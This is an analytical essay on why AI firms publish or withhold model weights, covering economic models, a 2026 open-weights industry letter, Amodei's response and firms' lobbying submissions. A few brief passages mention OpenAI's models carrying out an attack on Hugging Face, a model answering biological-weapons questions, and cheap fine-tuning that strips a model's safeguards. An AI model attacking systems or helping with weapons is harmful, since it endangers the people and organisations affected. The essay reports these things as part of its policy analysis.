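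Habibi's model also applies to lobbying. Suppose the firm could make the open-source community more or less productive, for instance by influencing regulation. With a small lead, it would want the community to do well because it plans to publish. If its lead grew large, it would want the community to do badly, even if its applications stayed the same, because the open alternative limits its fees.

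### Habibi's evidence

To test the threshold, Habibi compared 86 models by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with a 100-point scale. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open model of its time, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release weights than other organizations. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as likely to release weights as organizations that aren't for-profit.

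These are correlations, and with only three large companies in the sample, Meta's policy may account for much of the last result. The first result is more useful. A model's score made almost no difference once Habibi had accounted for its lead over open models. That fits the commercial explanation, but the regression can't separate a commercial motive from concern about marginal risk, because the danger a release adds depends on the same lead.

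Habibi also examined whether outsiders respond to a release, using LLaMA, which Meta made available to researchers on February 24, 2023. The study compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub between about 6,400 language model researchers outside Meta and about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity fell in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, and then rose for several weeks. The estimated increase ranges from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

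The comparison group is the weakness, because interest in language models was surging in early 2023, which would have raised the researchers' activity but not the other programmers', even without LLaMA. OpenAI also released GPT-4 on March 14. Using only the days before that, Habibi still found a significant though smaller increase. However, nobody recorded which researchers used LLaMA, and Habibi is cautious about calling the effect causal. Even if it was, publishing would benefit Meta only if the additional research improved Meta's products.

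### Customers who learn from use

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a different kind of lead. Their incumbent developer has a customer already used to its product, a company that adapts the model for an application, but its model is no better than its rival's.

The game lasts two periods. In the first, the incumbent sets a high or low fee per use and chooses how open to be, and the customer decides how much work to put into adapting the model. In the second, an entrant offers another model at the low fee, and the customer stays or switches. Openness here covers tools, documentation and licence terms as well as weights. It makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching easier later, because some of the published material works with the entrant's model too. What the customer has learned about the incumbent's model makes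 switching harder.

The customer stays with the incumbent if *kQ* is at least as large as *η*, where *Q* is how much the customer adapted and used the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learns from each unit of use, and *η* is the incumbent's openness. A low fee raises *Q*, so the incumbent can be more open without losing the customer.

The incumbent adopts one of three strategies. The figures below come from applying Xu and colleagues' formulas to the numbers in their main illustration, where full openness is 1.5.

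| Learning from use (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness (*η*) | Customer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | High | 1.5 | Switches |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | High | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Low | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the customer is worth keeping, so the incumbent restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent does better by charging little at first, because heavy early use ties the customer to the model even if it is quite open.

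A law requiring full openness could backfire in the last case. The incumbent could no longer keep the customer, so it would have no reason to charge a low fee and would raise it. The customer might then adapt the model less and use it less in the first period, even though the model was more open. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss exceeds the second-period gain from easier switching.

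With the same illustrative numbers, the trap appears only when *k* is above about 0.257, and the analysis covers values only up to about 0.267. Below 0.257, the law either helps or makes no difference. The trap can also disappear if customers can apply what they learn about one model to another. That seems likely for companies that already use several models in one application, as Amazon's Andy Jassy expects most to do. The result is a reason to check how a developer would change its prices, but it is a weak argument against openness requirements in general.

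The model also includes a fee that the customer pays the incumbent, no matter how open the incumbent is. This assumption fits Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its own cloud, but not a developer whose customers download the weights and run them elsewhere.

### How legal thresholds affect openness

A law can also reward openness without requiring it. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyze such rules, representing openness on a scale from 0 to 1.

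A regulator first announces how open a model must be to qualify and the penalty for falling short. The developer then bargains with a specialist company over how to divide their revenue, and chooses how open to make its model. Finally, the specialist improves the model for a particular use. Greater openness makes that work cheaper for the specialist but leaves it with more of the running costs. A more open model also earns the developer less direct revenue but a better reputation.

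Without any regulation, developers in this model keep strong models closed and open weaker ones partway, because a weak model earns little until a specialist has improved it. With regulation, a developer complies only if the penalty is at least

threshold × [initial performance + final performance × (revenue share − reputational gain − running cost)].

The revenue share is the developer's share with a closed model, and the last two terms are also per unit of performance. A stricter threshold therefore needs a larger penalty, and a better model generally does too. If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, so the rule costs money without increasing openness. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the developer may withdraw the model. For weak models, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off.

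Qiu and colleagues' prediction that strong models stay closed follows partly from their assumption that the cost of opening a model, including the cost of managing safety risks, rises with its performance. Their analysis also has no competing developers, so the result depends on a model's performance rather than its rank. A model that would have stayed closed two years ago may be worth opening now simply because others have overtaken it, but the analysis cannot represent this.

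### Exceptions to the simple rule

The example with a model and compute suggested that the more a firm earns from complements, the more it gains when models are free. This still holds when the free models belong to other firms.

The rule is less reliable for a firm's own model. In Habibi's analysis, owning more applications eventually weakens the incentive to publish, and a large enough lead outweighs the effect of the applications altogether. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the incumbent earns all its money from fees, yet its openness can fall by almost four fifths and then recover without any change in what it sells. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, a developer that sells no complement may still partly open a weak model to gain reputation and benefit from the specialist's improvements.

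### What an outsider can measure

Anyone can estimate a firm's rank from its models' benchmark scores, licences and list prices, and from the income by division that listed companies report, but the estimate involves two gaps. The gap between the firm's model and the best model of any kind shows how much the firm could charge if it kept the weights closed. Habibi's regression uses the gap to the best open model, which shows how much a release would add to what people can already get for free.

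In June 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was about seven points ahead of the best open model on Artificial Analysis' capability index, so Anthropic had a lead to protect. Nvidia gave up very little by publishing Nemotron 3 Ultra, the best American open model, because a better Chinese model was already free.

Outsiders can't observe some of the other variables: a firm's unreleased models, how it expects its rank to change, and how much its customers learn from use. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring customer learning by giving new tasks to teams with different amounts of experience with a model, then checking how much of the more experienced teams' advantage remains after a switch to another model. Without such tests, an observer could explain almost any degree of openness by assuming the right amount of learning, so the predictions below don't rely on customer learning.

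### Predictions from rank

The table combines rank with income. "Ahead" means that a firm's best model is clearly better than every open one.

| Main source of income | If ahead | If level or behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Publish, and defend open models | The same |
| Cloud services, advertising or software | Keep the best model closed and sell access; give weaker support to other firms' open models | Publish, and defend open models |
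| Access to models | Keep the best model closed; favour limits on open models or stay silent | Publish if the firm can also sell hosting or adaptation; defend open models |

Income alone did not clearly predict whether Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would release the weights of their own best models. Adding rank predicts that they will release weights when they are behind and stop when they get ahead. This prediction is only moderately certain, and less so for Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud rivals could host whatever they released. A firm far behind may also stop building large models and use other companies' models instead. Habibi finds that once free models are good, only large firms still gain from developing a new one.

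None of the theories quantifies "clearly better", so the fairest test is whether firms' behavior changes in the predicted direction. As a firm's lead over open models shrinks, it should become more willing to publish weights, even if its income has not changed. The prediction fails if firms regularly publish models far ahead of the open ones, or if they become more closed as they fall behind. Leaders may still publish a model, but it should be about as good as the best existing open model, because a release at that level takes few sales that free models were not already taking.

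OpenAI and Anthropic are poor cases for separating the effect of business model from that of competitive rank. Both sell access to their models and both have been among the leading developers, so income and rank predict the same behaviour. The informative cases are firms that sell access but trail their competitors, and firms that take the lead but earn their money in other ways.

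## The July 2026 industry letter on open weights

Between July 24 and 28, 2026, a total of 132 companies and other organizations signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter is a first test of the predictions based on income and rank, because so many firms responded to the same text within days.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

On July 16 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. In blind tests at Arena, a company that compares models, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.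 At first Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service, but it promised to publish the weights on July 27.

US officials had considered acting against Chinese models before. In 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have cut off American users who had no licence. The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that copied American models. The next day Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable,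 which Moonshot denied.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the Chinese models that same week. Shares in Nvidia and other chip makers had fallen after K3's launch because investors feared that cheaper, more efficient models would need less infrastructure. Huang disagreed, saying in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that "Free AI should be great for chips." This is the theory of complementary goods, and Nvidia gains more than any other company if it is right. Huang also had reason to reassure his shareholders. Moonshot's experience gives him some support, though, because demand for K3 was so high that the company ran short of computing power and briefly stopped taking new subscribers.

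### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The letter appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among them. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories that day, including OpenAI, but Axios reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. SpaceX also signed that weekend. Caixin Global counted 132 signatories by July 28, including Amazon. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on August 2, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on August 3.

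These totals count some interests more than once. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026) points out that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they had launched. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub both signed, as did IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

Accounts differ on who led the effort. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) called it Huang's letter, and Caixin Global also credited him. Huxiu named Microsoft, which hosted the text on its website, and Willison wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) named both companies. Huang shared the letter in his first post on X but described it only as one that Nvidia had signed. Who led it matters for the theory because income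 predicts strong support from Nvidia but only mild support from Microsoft.

The government did not impose the restrictions the signatories feared, at least in the following weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the administration backed off after the industry protested. It also reports that industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's September visit, so diplomacy may have been another reason. On August 5, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source saying that limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation.

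### What the signatories asked for

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, it called for narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying and opposed sweeping limits on a technique that many developers use.

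Much of the signatories' case was about cost and competition. They wrote that organizations should use cheap, specialized models for most tasks and save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". In effect, they were advising customers to buy less of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. They also welcomed more competition in chips, cloud services and applications. Nvidia's support for this was slightly odd because it profits from having few rivals in chips, though the statement does not itself create any new competitors.

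The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

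They also compared open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix faults because they can read the code. Huxiu objects that nobody can read billions of numbers in the same way. Outsiders can test a model more thoroughly with the weights than through an API, but the benefit also depends on fixing the faults they find. When volunteers fix a fault in open-source software, its maintainers can issue an update. A developer can publish a corrected model too, but an attacker will keep using the faulty one if the fault is useful.

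### Who signed

The table groups some of the better-known signatories by their main business. It compares the original letter with the August version.

| Main business | Among the first 25 | Added by August |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel, Groq, Cisco, Lenovo |
| Cloud and hosting | Microsoft, Hugging Face | Amazon, CoreWeave, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean, Together AI |
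| Applications, business software and security | Meta, IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike, Perplexity, Replit, Box | Uber, Spotify, SAP, Workday, Palo Alto Networks |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | General Catalyst, ARK Invest |
| Open-weight developers | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection, Black Forest Labs | Nous Research, Prime Intellect |
| Closed-model sellers | None | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX |
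| Non-profits | Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | EleutherAI, the Open Compute Project Foundation |

Some firms could go in several rows. SpaceX, for example, sells its Grok models but also rents computing power to Anthropic, and it has announced plans to publish Grok's weights.

Only two of the first 25 signatories mainly sell hardware, though Huang drew most of the attention. The largest group is companies that build products with models, and a free model cuts their costs. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells tools for making software, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". He also thought that a ban would set an awful precedent. Replit doesn't make its own models, so it has an interest in cheap ones.

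The non-profits' signatures are harder to explain by income. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes models, does not profit when chips sell or API prices fall, though it would lose much of its purpose if the government restricted open models. Its signature shows that an organization can support open weights without much revenue at stake, and some people inside the companies may also support them for reasons other than revenue.

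### Who did not sign

Anthropic, Apple and Oracle did not sign the August version. Oracle rents out computing power, and Apple sells computers that can run open models, so a simple reading of the theory would predict support from both. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose open weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish weights and had more to lose from American restrictions than almost anyone, did not sign either. The cloud software company Salesforce and the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab did not sign the letter but joined an Nvidia-led alliance that campaigns for open models.

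A company may be absent from a letter because nobody asked it to sign, its lawyers objected to a sentence, or it did not want to quarrel with the administration or a large customer. Anthropic's absence is more informative because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position.

### Amodei's statement

Critics accused Anthropic over the weekend of using safety to protect its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, warning that the company would not stop until it had crippled open source. Amodei replied late on July 27, after Moonshot had published K3's weights.

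In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Those without dangerous capabilities were a public good, he wrote, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers. He also argued that a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not address the real dangers. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so a rule about published weights would not stop it.

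His other concern was that open models might make misuse more likely because developers lose control of them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, so banning them from using it would not help. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and wrote that this had never been his goal.

Instead, he repeated his support for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also thought that testing could show open models to be safe enough, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. He wrote that the testing would work only if it were global and included China. He considered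 this possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-enabled biological weapons.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

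The signatories had been more cautious than Amodei's summary suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they did not claim that it always favours defenders. They disagreed with him more deeply about how much evidence of danger should justify a restriction. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted developers to test for danger before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with an open model, because the developer cannot recall it. But a test before release can only estimate the danger, and a mistaken result could keep a useful model from people who would never misuse it.

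### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on the day of Amodei's statement. The alliance develops and shares open security tools and campaigns for open models. The Next Web counted 37 members at launch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported more than 120 members by August 4, when Amazon joined, and The Decoder later reported more than 230.

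Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need models that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions after closed models had refused much of the work. Nvidia concedes that attackers can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry risks too and that the world needs both kinds. It asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

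The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a closed model's guardrails can obstruct a defender who urgently needs help. It also shows that keeping weights secret does not prevent an attack, since closed models carried out this one. But one case cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Closed developers can also reduce the obstruction by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer guardrails. Anthropic already does something similar through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to its models for cybersecurity. This works well for organizations that the developer has approved in advance, but less well for a small company that has no such approval and needs help as soon as it discovers a break-in.

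Nvidia also drew its examples from cybersecurity, while Amodei drew his from biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, so a model that finds flaws quickly may be very valuable to defenders. Developing a defence against a biological threat can take years. A single open-weight release could therefore help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, unless the developer had kept dangerous biological information out of the training data.

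K3 is weak evidence for either side's cybersecurity argument. On July 23 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly worse at cyber tasks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 probably added less danger than its general rank suggested, but it would also be less useful for defending against an attacker with a stronger model.

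Joining the alliance can take more effort than signing the letter, because some members contribute work. Amazon contributed software that limits what AI agents may do, and Mistral published the weights of a model that detects unsafe content. Members are also drafting guidelines for sharing reports of AI security incidents and near misses. But most of the contributions are tools used alongside a model. A company can give these away and still keep its best model closed, so membership is weak evidence of whether it would publish a frontier model.

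### How the predictions fared

The table compares each firm's response with the prediction from its income.

| Firm | Predicted position on others' open models | What it did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Strong support | Signed on the first day, promoted the letter and launched the alliance | Good |
| Amazon | Support | Signed by July 28 and joined the alliance in August | Good |
| Microsoft | Mild support | Signed on the first day and hosted the letter | Right direction, but more active than predicted |
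| Alphabet | Ambiguous | Google signed over the first weekend | No test |
| Meta | Support | Signed on the first day | Good |
| OpenAI | Opposition or silence | Signed within days | Poor |
| Anthropic | Opposition or silence | Did not sign; opposed a ban and supported mandatory testing | Partial |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft resells other developers' closed models, but none of the signatories sold one of its own. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because very few companies sell such models. Only three of the roughly 270 signatories in August clearly did: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. A random selection of 25 from the 270 would have had about a 75% chance of including none of the three.

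The seven firms in the table make a fairer comparison. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed on the first day, while the three that sell their own closed frontier models, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not. Three signers picked at random from the seven would include none of those three sellers about 11% of the time. The result slightly supports the theory, but seven firms are too few for a firm conclusion.

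The prediction based on Google's income was ambiguous, so its later signature does not contradict it. Judging by rank, a leading firm with a cloud business seemed likely to give weaker support, and signing a little late is consistent with that. But Google's decision to sign fits badly with the simpler claim that sellers of closed models resist open ones.

OpenAI is the clearest failed prediction, because its income and rank both predicted opposition or silence, but it signed. Two days before the letter, a spokesperson had told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", so the signature was not a sudden public reversal. However, the company also wanted a national framework for evaluating models and had reportedly urged officials to restrict Chinese rivals.

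Forlini suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason to sign that the theory leaves out, which is that a government that can ban a Chinese model can also interfere with an American one. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off worldwide because it could not easily enforce the rule. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. A closed developer could therefore dislike free competitors and still prefer them to a government that decides which models can go on sale.

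The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which makes the difference between the two companies harder to explain. One possible reason is that officials had named Anthropic as the victim of Moonshot's distillation, whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Chinese developers had copied GPT models. The companies' leaders may also hold different views about risk. The letter alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

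Anthropic's response fits the prediction only loosely. Amodei spoke out against the ban, which would have protected his company from competition. But he defended only open models without dangerous capabilities, and he asked for action on distillation, as the theory predicts a closed developer would. Anthropic's critics, who expected it to campaign for a ban, were wrong about its public position.

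### How much a signature reveals

OpenAI's signature would be stronger evidence against the theory if OpenAI had given up much by signing. The letter did not commit any signatory to publish a model, spend money or support a particular bill. At least 25 organizations had already signed before OpenAI did, so one more name was unlikely to decide the government's policy. As an invented example, suppose restrictions on open models would be worth $1 billion to a closed developer, and its signature made them 0.1 percentage points less likely. Signing would then cost it $1 million on average, and it might easily gain more than that in goodwill.

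The government's position also made the letter easier to sign. On the day the letter appeared, Axios reported that the White House was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Chinese companies of theft, so a signatory could oppose a broad ban without openly contradicting official policy.

Pressure to sign increased as the list grew. On July 24 many companies had not signed, but by July 27 Anthropic was the most prominent one still missing, and its critics treated its absence as proof of its motives. Early signatures are therefore better evidence of what a company wants than later ones, which may partly reflect a wish to avoid the same criticism.

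The wording was also broad enough for companies with different policies to agree on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) described the letter as vague enough to allow several readings. The signatories opposed "premature" restrictions without defining the word, so a supporter of mandatory testing could sign while believing that testing is not a restriction or is no longer premature. OpenAI signed the letter, but according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI researchers had also helped shape *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of July 28 that asked Washington to develop international tools for slowing AI development. Supporting both documents is consistent, but neither shows what Altman would accept if a government wanted to restrict a particular open model.

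The signatories are also self-selected. Companies that care strongly about open weights are more likely to sign than indifferent ones, so 270 signatures do not show that most of the industry agrees. The growing total mainly shows that many companies saw an advantage in signing or no harm in it.

No public account lists which companies the organizers approached, or when. Axios wrote that Google and OpenAI had first abstained, which suggests they chose not to sign, but they may have just needed more time for approval. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, Google's executives were among those who built the case for open models in private, even though Google was not among the first 25 signatories. If that is correct, Google's absence on July 24 was not a sign of reluctance.

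## What firms told governments: submissions, bill letters and lobbying filings

The July 2026 letter was broad enough for firms with different policies to sign. Firms have less room to be vague in a government consultation, because officials ask everyone the same detailed questions. They have even less room when responding to a bill, because they must accept or oppose specific duties, thresholds and penalties.

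### The 2024 inquiry on open weights

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how the government should treat powerful models with widely available weights. In its request, NTIA observed that releases by Google, Meta, Mistral and others let developers fine-tune advanced models with ordinary computing resources. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* counts 362 comments. Microsoft (2024) and Hugging Face (2024) both replied, but Meta and OpenAI make the most useful comparison because Meta was publishing its leading models while OpenAI was selling access to its own.

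Meta (2024) asked the US government not to restrict American companies from publishing weights. It argued that other countries would fill the gap, and compared such limits to the export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government later relaxed. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop common risk tests that could help companies decide whether to release a model, but it opposed "hard law at this time".

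Meta also objected to using training compute as a legal threshold. A 2023 presidential order had required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta argued that training compute is a poor guide to danger because a smaller, fine-tuned model could be just as risky. The objection has merit, since training methods keep getting more efficient. It also suited Meta, which was about to train models large enough for such a threshold to matter.

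Meta argued for openness but wrote that not every model should be open. As examples, it said it had restricted access to Audiobox, which could help people imitate voices, and had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Citing an estimate that the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion to train, Meta wrote that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". It added that developers might reasonably choose differently because of their business models.

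Meta was therefore asking to be free to publish model weights and to stop publishing them when it chose. This is close to the prediction based on its income, that it would support other firms' open models but make no clear commitment about its own.

OpenAI (2024) described many paths to beneficial AI and welcomed both open releases and API access, but it put more weight than Meta did on the advantages of an API. Working with Microsoft, it had recently closed accounts used by hackers linked to foreign governments, which it said it could not have done if the weights had been public. It also argued that developers should test open models with the kinds of modifications people might make, and should take more care over release as models become more capable.

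OpenAI did not ask for a ban, but every danger it cited as made worse by open weights was one that its own product handled better. The theory predicts this of a closed developer, but an honest expert would also have written it, since closed developers do have an advantage in monitoring.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for new dangers and be ready to act. This was closer to Meta's request than to any argument for limits.

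### The 2025 request on the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration asked a much wider question in February 2025, when it invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. A page run by NITRD, the government's research coordination office, lists 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, calls them an unprecedented snapshot of what the interested parties wanted.

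Besides open models, the companies' requests covered electricity, chip controls and a single national standard in place of differing state laws, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Nobody had to discuss open weights, so a firm's choice to raise them is informative in itself. Many respondents did raise them, and Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) found both companies and research bodies praising open-source AI.

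OpenAI's submission treated open models mainly as a matter of foreign competition. It described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and proposed that the United States and its closest allies prohibit Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reports that OpenAI also wanted clearer treatment of open-source AI under export controls. Mozilla and IBM raised similar concerns. These requests are compatible because OpenAI could favour American open models while trying to keep out the Chinese ones that were then its strongest free competitors.

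Anthropic mostly asked for government testing, tighter chip controls and more electricity. Its main example of why testing mattered was DeepSeek's R1, an open model. Anthropic said R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones. It did not think R1 was a direct threat to national security, but it argued that the government should be able to examine any model, foreign or American, soon after it appears on the open internet.

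Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google wanted public investment, "balanced" export controls, partnerships with the national laboratories and a federal law that would override state rules. When Fortune (2025) compared the large companies' proposals after the deadline, Meta, the best-known American publisher of weights, was the only one that had not publicized its own. The White House later released the submissions, and Meta's submission defended open models as essential to competing with China.

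The table sets the two consultations side by side. A dash means that the subject was not among the organization's main points.

| Organization and year | Support for open models | Conditions or help requested | Rules opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Strong, but case by case | Common federal tests of risk | Binding law for now, compute thresholds, broad limits on release |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Moderate, alongside APIs | Testing that allows for modified copies; more care as capability grows | – |
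| Meta, 2025 | Strong | Policies that help American open models compete with China's | Export controls on open models |
| IBM, 2025 | Strong | Clearer export rules, wider government use of AI | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2025 | Strong | Help for start-ups | Rules on building models, as opposed to harmful uses of them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Moderate | Clearer export rules; bans on risky Chinese models in allied countries | Differing state laws |
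| Google, 2025 | – | Public investment, work with national laboratories | Differing state laws, export controls it considered unbalanced |
| Anthropic, 2025 | – | Government testing of foreign and American models, tighter chip controls | – |

The four entries that most strongly support open weights come from a firm that sells advertising, one that sells business software and consulting, and one that invests in start-ups building on other people's models. The three firms that sell access to leading closed models either gave open weights less prominence or cited them as a reason for testing or trade restrictions. The firms' sources of income therefore match their positions in these submissions fairly well.

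Firms with different business models differed more in emphasis, though, than in what they asked the government to do. None of the firms selling closed models asked for a general limit on American open models. A firm that wanted one might have seen little point in asking, because the new administration had already made clear that it preferred less regulation. The final Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open models and left each developer to decide whether to publish, much as Meta had proposed the year before.

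### Federal appeals in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the federal debate had moved from open models in general to who should test the most capable ones. On July 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted the federal government to lead the testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers of the strongest systems would also have to undergo independent audits, report incidents, meet security standards and protect whistleblowers.

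Lehane did not discuss open weights, but much of the plan works only if somebody controls access to a model. He wanted the strongest tools to reach government, infrastructure operators, allies and "trusted partners" quickly, and he endorsed Altman's idea of an American-led forum that would supply the technology to countries and companies that follow its rules. A developer can offer a closed model on those terms, but not one that anyone can download, so a policy organized around trusted access would tend to favour closed developers even if it never mentioned open weights.

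The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 14. Its *BSA Letter to US Senate Commerce Committee on AI Legislative Priorities* (2026) supported narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security, along with one national standard that would override state laws.

In December the group addressed open models specifically. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group listed lower AI costs among several benefits of these models for companies across the economy. This fits the theory in the same way as the software companies' signatures on the July letter.

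MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'* lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the group's members. But a trade group's appeal is poor evidence of what any single member wants, because members often accept statements they would not have written when the group is useful to them on other subjects. The appeal does show that OpenAI's interests differ from those of many companies it works beside in Washington, some of which are presumably also its customers.

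### California's SB 1047 and modified copies

State bills are a stronger test of the theory than consultations because they can burden open developers in ways that closed developers avoid. California's SB 1047, from 2024, is an example. It would have made companies test large models to prevent catastrophes, as Myrow reported in *California could be the first state to require standards* when lawmakers passed the bill that August.

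In its final form, the bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone else had fine-tuned cheaply. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the bill's threshold for original training.

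Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. If someone downloaded an open model, trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests and shared it, the altered copy would still have counted as the original developer's derivative. A closed developer formally had the same duty, but its customers could fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service, so the developer could monitor and stop them.

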